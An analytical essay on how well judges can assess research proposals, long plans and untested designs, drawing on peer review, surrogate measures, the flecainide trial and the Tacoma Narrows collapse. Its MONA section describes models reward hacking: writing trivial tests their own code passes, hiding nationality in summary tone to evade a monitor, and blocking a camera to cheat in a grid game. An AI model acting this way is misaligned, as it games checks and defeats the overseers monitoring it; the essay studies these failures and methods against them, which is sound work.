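The judges had spent months doing the work themselves before they judged anyone else's. Kirgis and colleagues chose them because ordinary peer review is too unreliable, even for finished papers. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. The judges' verdicts are better informed, but there are only two of them. The judges also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and logs so that others can check them, and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

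The agents also had access to AI reviewers, one of which saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a hint that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case developers could train on the AI reviewer's verdicts. But they can't tell, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected them.

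But like the human reviewers in Schmaling and Gallo's experiment, the AI reviewers were better at noticing faults than at weighing them. The AI reviewer mostly gave "Weak Reject" to papers that the authors rejected outright. Another reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. The AI reviews also listed fatal problems next to minor ones without saying which mattered most. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but left the weak experiments unchanged.

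### What still works for choosing research directions

Critiques help remove bad proposals. A critic can point out that somebody has already done the experiment, that the sample is too small, or that the measure is circular, and a judge can usually check such a claim in much less time than it took to write the proposal. Once the obvious failures are gone, judging is no longer easier than writing, because every remaining proposal has some faults and the judge has to decide which ones matter.

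Ratings of research proposals predict later success only weakly. Their predictive validity is around 0.1, so nearly all the variation in ratings is unrelated to that success. Training an AI system on these ratings would also give it an incentive to avoid the most novel ideas.

Splitting the judgement into parts doesn't make it easier. The Canadian reviewers in Tamblyn and colleagues' study scored each research programme on separate criteria, such as the concept and the approach, and agreed less on each criterion than on the total score. Debate has the same limit here as it does for forecasts. Two debaters can settle whether a method has worked before, but they can't settle whether it will lead to anything important until someone tries it.

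Training on outcomes works for research where results come quickly and success can be measured with a number, such as making a program run faster. For other research, the judge can sometimes get an early result from a pilot study. Suppose a one-month pilot's result correlates at 0.5 with the full project's outcome. Running ten pilots and continuing the best would gain 0.77 standard deviations, more than five times as much as choosing by panel score. Ten pilots used to be expensive, but where the experiments run on computers, agents like those in Kirgis and colleagues' study can now do most of the labour.

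However, a pilot that is too small may have a correlation no better than the panel's. The same agents discarded their best ideas because of tests that were too small to show anything. Someone still has to judge whether each test was fair, but that is easier than judging the idea because the data and sample size can be inspected.

In fields where even a pilot takes years, a funder can do little more than reject flawed proposals and spread its money over many of the others, including some its reviewers find strange.

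## Judging a long plan before its consequences appear

A funder can spread its money over many research projects, but a company building a factory abroad or a government reforming its pensions usually has to commit to one plan. A judge can assess in advance whether each step of such a plan looks right, or wait to see whether the plan works.

Judging a plan in advance leaves time to change it and takes far less work than carrying it out, but the judgment depends on how well the judge understands what each step will lead to. The outcome is better evidence, but it arrives after the money has been spent and any harm has happened. It is also a single result of many decisions. If a factory is losing money after eight years, the judge knows that something went wrong, but not whether it was the site, the suppliers or a recession.

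### Small errors on every step

Suppose a plan has 12 necessary steps, and each has a 95% chance of succeeding if the ones before it have. The plan then works with probability 0.95¹², or about 54%. A judge who reads it one step at a time will find nothing to object to, since each step is very likely to succeed, but the plan still fails almost half the time.

If a plan has 12 independent steps that must all succeed, a judge who gives each step a 93% chance will put the plan's chance at 42%, while one who gives each step 97% will put it at 69%. Hardly anyone can judge a step that finely. Even with good records, measuring a 95% success rate to within two percentage points (two standard errors) would take about 475 similar steps.

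The estimate is this far off only because the judge is too optimistic at every step. If the judge were instead two points too high on some steps and two points too low on others, at random, the errors would mostly cancel, and the final estimate would typically be off by about four points.

People can also repair plans as they go. If they notice a failed step at once and can retry it with the same 95% chance, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the plan works 97% of the time. Misjudging each step's chance by the same two points then gives an estimate of 94% or 99% for the plan, so the error hardly matters. A judge should therefore ask whether anyone would notice if a step failed, and whether they could repeat or undo it. These questions are often easier to answer than how likely the step is to work.

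### What waiting costs

A judge relying on outcomes alone would need to see a plan run about 67 times to distinguish a 42% success rate from a 54% one by two standard errors. Nobody can run a pension reform that many times. AI agents can repeat many of their tasks, so developers do train them on outcomes, but outcomes become less informative as the tasks get longer. An agent that gets each of 12 steps right half the time will finish the whole task about once in 4,096 attempts, which leaves training almost no successes to reinforce.

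*h1* (2025) describes this problem and suggests training on short chains of steps first, then lengthening them. *KLong* (2026) deals with tasks that can take an agent more than 12 hours, so training on complete runs is infeasible. Its developers raised the time limit gradually and had a judge model score the agent's code against a detailed list of criteria. Both methods need a way to score partly finished work. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), says this need is why feedback on individual steps has become a central problem in training agents for long tasks.

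Waiting for the outcome can still be the better choice. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that training on outcomes alone can be enough for agents that carry out everyday tasks in apps. Developers can check the end result of such tasks, and a failed attempt in a test environment harms nobody.

*Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) points out that feedback on individual steps is harder to apply to long pieces of writing than to reasoning problems, because a passage can be good in many ways. The same is true of most steps in a business plan. A long plan may also have too many steps to read. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) warns that a long agent run can exceed what its user can follow, and looks for a monitor that picks out the decisions worth checking and shows the evidence for each. Such a monitor would save the user time, but it would have to judge which decisions matter.

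### Stand-in measures

A judge who can't wait years to see a plan's outcome can use a stand-in measure, which is an early or easy measurement used in place of that outcome. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which looks at how companies do this, describes the simplest version. A company measures a change's effect during a typical experiment, which may last a week, possibly multiplies it by a conversion factor, and treats the result as the long-run effect.

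The surrogate index, which Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed in 2019, combines several short-run measurements into one prediction:

1. Collect past records that include both people's short-run results and their long-run outcomes, and fit a model that predicts the outcomes from the results.
2. Run a new experiment that gives some people the treatment, and measure only their short-run results.
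3. Use the model to predict everyone's long-run outcome. The difference between the treated and untreated groups' average predictions is the estimated long-run effect.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind using short-run results to estimate a treatment's long-run effect. The first is that no hidden factor in the experiment influences both who gets the treatment and how they do, which random assignment ensures. The second is that short-run results predict long-run outcomes in the experiment as they did in past records. The third, called surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the short-run results the researchers measured.

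It helps to write the true long-run effect as

β × ΔS + δ

ΔS is how much the treatment changes the stand-in measure, β is how much the long-run outcome changes for each unit change in that measure, and δ is the treatment's effect on the outcome by other routes. The index estimates only the effect through the stand-in measure, and surrogacy is the assumption that δ is zero.

Sometimes δ is close enough to zero. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that an index's estimates of a treatment's effect on revenue over 18 months were indistinguishable from the actual effect when the index used more than a month of data. Choosing a policy by its effect on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) tried the method on 200 experiments at Netflix. Measuring long-run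 effects directly is more reliable, but the paper concludes that running more, shorter tests probably makes up for the lost reliability.

A trial of heart drugs shows how badly a stand-in measure can fail. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and some survivors have extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that suppressing these beats seemed sensible because they reduce the amount of blood the heart pumps and can develop into a much more dangerous loss of rhythm. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they also prevented sudden death.

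According to *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991), the trial randomised only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress. The drugs therefore improved the stand-in measure, but Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of 743 on a placebo (3.5%).

*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* explains that the drugs suppressed the extra beats but also caused fatal rhythm problems. A later review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, attributes the extra deaths to scarring and poor blood supply in the patients' hearts. In the formula's terms, δ was large and harmful, and counting extra beats could not reveal it. Safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm problems, particularly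 in people with heart disease. A judge who had also asked what else the drug did might have found this warning.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives a commercial example in which a change to a service increases use in the short run but also makes more people leave in the long run. Training an AI system on a stand-in measure makes such cases more likely, because the system is rewarded for anything that raises the measure, whatever its long-run effect.

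Checking δ requires waiting for the outcomes of some similar treatments. A company that runs hundreds of experiments a year can do this. For a thirty-year plan, the records linking early results to final outcomes would have to start thirty years ago, and the link may have changed since.

### How well experts foresee results

Without a tested stand-in measure, the judge has to rely on experience. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Milkman and colleagues ran 54 four-week programmes at the same time to get members of a gym chain to exercise more. They asked impartial judges to forecast which programmes would work best, and the judges failed to predict this. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%, and the best one gave people a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout.

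The programmes lasted only four weeks and concerned human motivation, which most people have opinions about. But they shared a goal and a format, so the judges had to tell apart options that may have looked about equally good. The judges might do better at spotting a hopeless programme. A short test can also mislead, since only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended.

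Venture capitalists judge longer plans, with a lot of money at stake. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, obtained the scores that partners at one large, successful firm gave companies when first investing in them. The scores had a correlation of 0.1 with the multiple of its investment that the firm got back, and companies that did extremely well had about the same initial scores as those that failed. Like the similarly low correlation between NIH panels' scores and later citations, this one covers only funded work, so the partners may be better at rejecting bad companies than at ranking the ones they fund. Investors also get little of the quick, clear feedback that trains good judgement, because a company may take years to succeed or fail.

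The firm did well despite this. About 62% of its investments lost money, but 10% returned more than five times the amount invested. Kerr and colleagues attribute this to the way venture capitalists fund companies in stages. Each stage is tied to a milestone, such as showing that the technology works or that customers will buy the product, and the investors stop funding the company if the results are bad.

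One example is a project that costs $110 to launch and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. It loses $10 on average, so nobody should fund it. Suppose a test comes out well 10% of the time, and a good result raises the project's chance of success to 10%. After a good result, the project is worth $890 on average (10% of $10,000, minus $110). Since that happens 10% of the time, the test is worth up to $89, even though nobody has got better at judging the original plan.

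Staging requires a test that is cheap, early and informative. It suits software better than renewable energy, because a company can try software on customers within weeks but may have to build a large plant to find out whether an energy technology pays. The judge also has to be willing to stop a failing project. Kerr and colleagues say that some of the best venture capital firms abandon projects most often, while managers in large companies may keep a failing project going to protect their careers.

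### Approving each step of an AI's plan

An AI system trained on outcomes may also learn to influence the measurement. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that the designer would not want. The system can set up the hack in an early step and collect the reward later, and each step may look harmless.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that removes the incentive for such plans even if nobody can detect them. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the system to choose each action to maximise

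reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with the opinion of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task:

reward now + overseer's approval

The system can still learn to make long plans, but only from the overseer's foresight. A high reward doesn't reinforce the earlier actions that led to it, so the system gains nothing by preparing a hack.

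Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a language model that first wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to earn a high reward by writing correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA and the same grader, its reward was lower, but its code did better on separate, thorough tests.

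In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications, then decided on each loan from its own summary. The researchers had built the data so that the applicant's nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. The model with ordinary training hid nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's. The monitor didn't detect this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as was possible without using nationality.

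The overseer has to approve a step because it looks sensible, without using the outcome to check. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from the summary, the hidden signals came back, because summaries containing them led to better decisions.

In a podcast interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's developers at Google DeepMind, discussed when this might fail. Filan pointed out that an overseer won't encourage the hack if they don't foresee the high reward or if they see how the system would get it. The risk comes from an overseer who can tell that a business plan will make large profits but not that it will do so by fraud. Lindner thought a person thinking a plan through was unlikely to foresee the profits but not the fraud. He accepted that this could happen if the approval came from a prediction market, where some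 traders would bet on the profits without caring how they arose.

MONA also does not prevent all problems within a single step. The model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, so the step has to be small enough for the overseer to evaluate. David Lindner gave the example of letting a research agent work for an hour and then judging its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. He added that producing the approval takes a lot of resources.

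A system trained with MONA won't learn good plans whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Filan replied that commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and that an overseer needs only to recognise a good move, not to invent one. He suggested training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass the amateur. David Lindner expected MONA to produce systems much more capable than their overseers, because he finds it much easier to judge research proposals than to come up with them.

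The weak record of grant panels is a reason to doubt how much MONA can help. MONA guards against an AI system that exploits its overseer over many steps, but not against an overseer who is mistaken about what works. If the overseer thinks a step with a 93% chance of success has a 97% chance, the system learns to take that step, and its training never uses the later failures to correct it. Farquhar and colleagues found that MONA could tolerate quite noisy approval in a simple grid game, but random noise does less harm than consistent optimism.

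*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a small follow-up by Heath (2026), tested what happens when approval has to be learned. In the same grid game, an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera to score twice. In the published results, agents with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while agents with ideal approval never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the ideal approval with simple models trained to predict it. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

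This may be weak evidence about MONA, because Heath trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most set-ups only once. He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. But the ideal approval came from someone who already knew the value of every move in a tiny game, and nobody has that knowledge for a pension reform.

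### What a judge of long plans can use

Critiques are more useful for long plans than their accuracy on any one step suggests. If all 12 steps are necessary, a critic can reject the plan by showing that one of them can't work. A critic can also ask what other effects a step has, which nobody asked firmly enough about flecainide. But a plan with a 54% chance of success may contain no bad step for a critic to find.

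Debate is limited here as it is for forecasts, because nobody can yet check whether people will still want the factory's products in eight years. Decomposition has the compounding problem, so the judge should at least multiply the estimates for the steps together and see how the result changes when every step is a little worse.

Training on outcomes keeps judging a plan much easier than producing it when the results are quick, safe and checkable. If the AI system could tamper with the results, MONA is safer, but it needs an overseer who can tell which steps are useful, so judging may take considerable effort.

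A judge of a plan that takes years can help most by approving one stage at a time and deciding beforehand which result would end the project. The judge then only has to assess whether the next test is fair and informative, as with a pilot study. Some plans commit everything at the start and produce no results for decades. For these, the judge can only reject plans with a clearly broken step and prefer whichever of the rest would be easiest to reverse.

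## Judging a first-of-a-kind design that cannot be tested

A company can pay for a factory in stages and stop if an early result is bad, but engineers can learn very little from half a suspension bridge about how the whole one will behave in a storm. They can test the complete design only by building it. Until then, a judge can check only the drawings, calculations and parts. This takes much less work than designing the bridge, but it mostly catches the kinds of mistake that engineers already know about.

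### How engineers judge a new design

To judge a design, engineers first list the loads the structure must carry, calculate the force in each part and compare it with what the part can bear. A second engineer can repeat this calculation much faster than the first one designed the structure, because the first had to choose between many possible arrangements. But the calculation covers only the listed loads and the behaviour the equations describe.

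Component tests replace some assumptions with measurements, but each test covers only the conditions the tester supplies, and in a new design those may be guesses. In a chemical plant with ten steps, for example, what reaches each later step depends on the steps before it. If the first step is new, nobody can be sure what the other nine will receive.

Scale models show how parts behave together, but shrinking a structure changes the balance of forces in it. A beam made of the same steel at one hundredth of full size has a cross-section 10,000 times smaller and weighs a million times less, so its own weight stresses it a hundred times less. Builders can correct for this by adding weights or changing the material, but they first have to decide which forces to reproduce.

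NASA's technology readiness levels record how far testing has gone. Level 1 means that scientists have observed the basic principle, level 6 that a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, and level 9 that the actual system has done its job in real use. The levels help a judge find the least-tested part of a design. The judge still has to decide what counts as a relevant environment, and a design made entirely of level 9 parts may combine them in a way nobody has tried.

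Engineers who had no part in the work can also review it. They may notice something the designer overlooked, but they usually have far less time than the designer had, and they may have learned the same theory.

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

All of this went wrong at once with a bridge in Washington State. According to *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* (2022), in the structural engineering magazine STRUCTURE, the state's engineer, Clark Eldridge, first designed a conventional suspension bridge for about $11 million, with trusses 25 feet deep to stiffen the roadway against the strong local winds. By most accounts, the federal agency funding the bridge thought this was too expensive. Leon Moisseiff, one of the best-known bridge designers in the country, replaced the trusses with solid girders 8 feet deep and brought the cost below $7 million. His main span was 72 times as long as it was wide, a higher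 ratio than any earlier bridge's.

Moisseiff relied on deflection theory, which accounts for how the deck and the cables carry loads together. According to the theory, a long, heavy span needs much less stiffening, because its weight holds the cables steady.

Three engineers reviewed the design in August 1938. They reported that they had not had time to check the stresses in the cables and trusses, but had full confidence in Moisseiff. They noticed that the design's narrowness was unprecedented, but they applied the same theory to it and concluded that the span could safely be even longer. Another reviewer, T. L. Condon, wrote that he wasn't qualified to check such a long span. He thought the design was probably sound and recommended considering a wider deck before work began, but the state kept Moisseiff's design.

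The deck moved in the wind even during construction. After the bridge opened in July 1940, it rose and fell in waves high enough for drivers to lose sight of oncoming cars. On 7 November, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, the deck began to twist instead, tilting up to 45 degrees each way, and most of the main span fell into the water.

In their 1941 report, quoted in STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, federal investigators found that the bridge was well designed to resist all the static forces, including wind, that engineers usually considered. So the reviewers might have found nothing wrong even if they had checked every stress. The calculations showed how far a steady wind would push the deck, but the investigators warned that criteria for static forces do not necessarily apply to dynamic ones. Engineers still disagree about the details of the collapse, but the main explanation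 is torsional flutter, in which the deck's twisting changes the air flow around it in a way that makes it twist more.

The danger was partly known in 1938. According to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, wind had damaged or destroyed light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, most recently in 1889, and engineers had responded by building stiffer ones. By the 1930s, leading designers blamed those failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. Moisseiff and the reviewers all trusted deflection theory, so they were prone to the same errors, and their agreement was weak evidence that the design was safe. Someone who knew nothing of the theory but asked what had destroyed earlier bridges of this kind might have judged the design better.

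The investigators said the federal agencies were justified in trusting the consultants' experience and reputation. That may be fair, but Moisseiff had earned his reputation on wider and heavier bridges. He was a consultant on the most famous of them, and Tacoma was the first suspension bridge on which he was chief structural engineer.

### What a clean record proves

The bridge stood for 126 days after it opened, and it is possible to work out how much that proved. If something fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

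(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. The approximation 3/n works for n above about 30, and the exact formula gives the smaller cases:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out, with 95% confidence |
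|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that a design fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 uses without a failure. A first unit has not been used at all, and one success rules out only failure rates above 95%. If each day at the Tacoma Narrows Bridge counts as a trial, 126 days ruled out daily failure rates above 2.4%. A bridge with that failure rate would last 42 days on average. Even that limit is too optimistic, because a calm day in July doesn't test how a bridge behaves in a November wind.

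Much more testing is needed when the required failure rate is very low. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper, concludes that nobody can do enough testing to measure the reliability of software on which lives depend. Aviation authorities, for example, want catastrophic failures to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

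Engineers have tried to avoid this by having separate teams write several versions of a program. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* points out that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates. If one failure in 100 affects all three versions, they will fail together about once in 100,000 hours, or 10,000 times as often. The same problem affects a design review by several people who rely on the same theory.

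When a design has had few trials or none, the estimate of its failure rate depends mostly on what the judge believed beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend stating that belief as a probability distribution (a prior) and updating it with any data. They warn that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting estimates. After ten trials without a failure, a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely gives an expected rate of 1/12, or 8.3%, while another common prior gives 1/22, or 4.5%.

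Using the 95% limit as a cautious estimate can also lead to choosing the worse design. Suppose a new pump has passed all 30 of its tests and the old one fails 5% of the time. A judge who takes the new pump's failure rate to be 9.5%, the 95% limit, will keep the old pump. But if every failure rate was equally likely before the tests, there is about an 80% chance that the new pump is better.

### How well estimators do on new plants

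Looking at how earlier first-of-a-kind designs turned out can give a better prior. Merrow, Phillips and Myers did this for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (1981). They obtained confidential data from 34 firms on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants, most of which used some new technology. The firms had estimated each plant's cost several times as the project progressed.

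| Estimate | Range engineers expected, as % of final cost | Actual average | Range within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 60–140% | 49% | 27–72% |
| Second | 70–130% | 62% | 40–85% |
| Third | 80–120% | 78% | 63–92% |
| Fourth | 90–110% | 83% | 71–95% |
| Last | 95–105% | 93% | 85–101% |

The first estimate was on average less than half of the plant's eventual cost, even after Merrow and colleagues removed the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather. Most of the remaining error came from how much of the technology was new, how well the firm had defined the project and how complex the plant was.

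Many of the plants also produced less than expected. Firms usually assumed a plant would run at 85% or more of its design capacity after an initial period. Of the 43 plants with production data, 22 fell short of that in months 7 to 12, and 23% produced less than half of their design capacity. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of design capacity, while the rest averaged 66%.

Merrow and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted these results well:

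output (% of capacity) = 86 − 9.7N + 0.33B − 4.1W − 18S

N is the number of process steps that nobody had used commercially before. B is the percentage of the equations for heat and material flow that came from data on earlier plants. W is the engineers' rating, from 0 to 5, of the trouble they had with waste during development, and S is 1 if the plant mainly processes solids and 0 otherwise. The prediction is 65% for a liquids plant with three new steps, half its equations based on earlier data and a waste rating of 2, and 47% for the same plant if it processes solids.

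The formula explained 90% of the variation in output. A judge can use it as soon as there is a basic diagram of the plant, so it is far cheaper than the firms' own engineering studies. For these plants, it was also more accurate than the usual assumption of 85% or more. But Merrow and colleagues measured its accuracy on the same plants they had used to fit it, and they expected larger errors on other plants. The formula also can't identify which step will fail.

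Merrow and colleagues expected trouble where firms had joined proven steps in a new way, but the number of such links didn't help predict output once they had accounted for other factors. In these plants, new steps were a bigger problem than new combinations of proven ones. This is some comfort after Tacoma, but a sample of only 43 plants doesn't rule out an occasional disastrous combination.

The formula could also stop being useful once designers know about it. Merrow and colleagues noticed that some firms had already begun adding allowances based on their findings, so a judge who also applied the formula would correct twice. An AI system rewarded for a high predicted output would have an incentive to describe new steps as proven.

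Experts also struggle to predict whether a new treatment will work in a large trial, even after it has passed laboratory tests and small trials. In a 2021 study, Benjamin and colleagues asked 137 cancer specialists to forecast the results of randomised trials in their own fields. The specialists' average Brier score was about 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

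### The question nobody thinks to ask

A design can work as intended and still be disastrous. In Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator that they can build in a garage. The generator works, so they publish the plans. They never thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. The system would have said yes if asked, but it had no reason to bring it up. Anyone can now use the plans to build a thermonuclear warhead, and nobody can withdraw them.

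The generator would pass every test of how well it works as a generator, so better testing of its output wouldn't help. Wentworth concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety relies on a person asking the right questions. He thinks the problem gets worse as AI improves, because the most valuable problems to give it are too complicated for people to understand, which is where the dangers are least obvious.

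One reader objected that nothing is guaranteed to be safe, so what matters is how likely such a mistake is. Wentworth replied that a designer has to get a built-in safeguard right only once, while users who must remember to ask a question have to remember every time. If the chance of forgetting a vital question is 1 in 1,000 per use, there is a 63% chance that someone will forget it within 1,000 uses. The reader accepted this but thought accident rates could keep falling, as they have for centuries, because people learn how accidents happen and build tools to prevent them, and AI could help with this.

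Another reader thought the scenario was really about dangerous technology becoming widely available, and that the answer was to control access to it. Others doubted the physics or pointed out that bomb makers also need materials. These are fair criticisms of the example, but the user would be making the same mistake if the danger were more realistic.

The example also makes the problem look easier than it may be, because the AI knows about the bomb and is honest when asked. Routinely asking a question such as "How could someone misuse this?" would have been enough. The problem is harder when the list of possible side effects has no obvious end. In a LessWrong discussion, *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, someone asks whether the goal of designing a fusion reactor that limits radiation also covers toxic chemicals, waste heat and interference from the magnets,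 then goes on to stranger possibilities. The reply is to give the AI smaller tasks, such as building the auxiliary power system, and have people check each one. Checking each task would help with a coolant leak, but whether a generator can become a bomb depends on the whole design.

### Whether testing and iteration rescue the judge

A common reply to such examples is that people rarely have to judge a design on paper, because they can build it, see what goes wrong and fix it. If an AI system cheats on the tests for a program, the program doesn't work and its users notice. This is true for most products, and it explains why engineering succeeds as often as it does.

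It worked only partly for the process plants. Their average output rose from about 40% of capacity in the first three months to about 63% in months 7 to 9, then hardly improved. Merrow and colleagues say that a plant which still works badly after a year usually needs a lot more investment. The owners found out what was wrong only after they had paid for the plants.

Frederick Farquharson of the University of Washington tested a 54-foot model of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in a wind tunnel and recommended rounded attachments to help the wind flow past the girders. The authorities ordered the steel, but the bridge collapsed before anyone could fit it. Farquharson was trying to reduce the bridge's visible vertical waves. The twisting that destroyed the bridge first appeared on the morning it fell, and the investigators found some evidence that streamlining would have made twisting worse.

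The collapse helped later bridges. The replacement opened in 1950 with trusses 33 feet deep, and WSDOT says that bridges built with US federal money must now have wind-tunnel tests of a three-dimensional model. A cheap test for this danger existed by 1940, but engineers began using it routinely only because of the collapse.

Iteration therefore helps most when a fault shows up in a mild form first and there is time to react. It doesn't help the first bridge if the mild form looks harmless. For the garage generator, iteration starts after the plans are public, too late to undo the harm. For a similar reason, some tests of advanced AI systems are too dangerous to run.

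### How people check AI's designs

How easily people can check an AI system's design depends on the kind of design. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported that its model had designed up to 20 antibodies for each of 52 target molecules. Laboratory tests showed that about 16% of the antibodies attached to their targets, and that half of the targets had at least one antibody that attached. Because the antibodies could be tested, nobody had to judge from the designs whether they would work.

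But the failures weren't independent. If every design had an independent 16% chance, 20 attempts would have produced at least one success for 97% of the targets. Some targets must be much harder for the model than others, so making more designs for those may not help much. Attaching to a target is also only a proxy for curing a disease, which the cancer specialists found hard to predict.

Circuits can be even easier to check. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. The new circuit had to compute the same results as the old one, so engineers could verify it with methods they already used for chips.

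Google's claim about chip layout has been much harder to settle. In 2021 its researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the blocks of a chip in under six hours, with layouts that matched or beat those of human experts. Other researchers tried to reproduce this in 2023 and found that older methods and commercial software often did better. Google's team replied that these researchers had not trained the system on earlier chips and had used far less computing power.

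Google says it has used such layouts in several generations of its chips, and the chips work. That doesn't show whether the layouts are better than what people or other software would have produced, which is the point in dispute. To find out, someone would have to make rival layouts of the same chip with equal effort, but Google keeps many details of its chips private.

### Which schemes help with new designs

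Training on outcomes is the best way to teach an AI to design proteins, circuits and other things that a laboratory or a program can test cheaply. A failed antibody costs little, and how convincing the design looks doesn't affect the test result. But a system rewarded only for antibodies that attach to their target won't learn to avoid toxic ones.

Critiques are the most useful aid for judging designs that nobody can test whole. If a critic reports that wind destroyed several narrow suspension bridges, the judge can check that claim. An AI critic could search the entire history of engineering failures, which no panel with a few days can do. The critic should work from that history as well as from the designer's theory, or it will share the designer's blind spots. The judge also has to act on the criticism. Condon suggested widening the Tacoma Narrows Bridge before it was built, but the design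 was not widened.

Arguing about Moisseiff's deck could have led two debaters to ask for a wind-tunnel test, but neither would have thought of it if both had accepted deflection theory.

Decomposition is good for finding weak parts but tends to miss faults in the whole design, such as flutter or the bomb. Human ratings add little where the raters mainly trust the designer's reputation or the theory behind the design. Weak-to-strong generalisation needs known results on similar designs, and an unprecedented design may behave differently because of what is new about it. Moisseiff, for example, had extended a successful theory to a shape that no one had built.

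A judge who can't test the whole design can still count the new steps and lower the promised performance accordingly, as Merrow and colleagues did, or ask for a version closer to designs that already work. Bridge engineers who have studied Eldridge's original plan for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which would have cost about $4 million more, believe a bridge built to it would still be standing.

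## Checking whether a report has left something out

The engineers who reviewed Moisseiff's design could check every figure in it without being reminded of the light bridges that wind had destroyed. The same problem comes up with any report meant to sum up what is known, such as a literature review or the notes from a doctor's appointment. A judge can check a cited claim by opening one source, but checking for missed sources requires searching again, which may take as long as the first search did.

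### Existence and completeness

Auditors separately check whether the items in a company's accounts are real and whether anything is missing. Under *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, a company that publishes accounts is claiming that its assets exist and its recorded transactions took place. It is also claiming completeness, meaning that the accounts include everything they should.

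Checking that the contents of a report are accurate doesn't show whether the report is complete. Masomo Msingi, a site with study notes for accountants, gives the example of a stock count. An auditor who picks items from the company's records and looks for them on the shelves learns whether the recorded stock exists. To learn whether the records are complete, the auditor has to pick items off the shelves and look for them in the records, because an unrecorded item can't turn up in a sample of the records, however large.

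Checking all 80 citations in a literature review would show whether the review is accurate about those studies, but not whether it left out a relevant one. To find omissions, a judge would have to start from the relevant studies and check that the review includes them. That is harder than checking that everything on a warehouse's shelves is in its records, because no single collection holds every relevant study. Asking whoever wrote the review doesn't settle it either, because a writer who overlooked a study would honestly reply that nothing was missing. The PCAOB standard likewise doesn't accept answers from a company's own staff as sufficient evidence by themselves.

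### Comparing two searches

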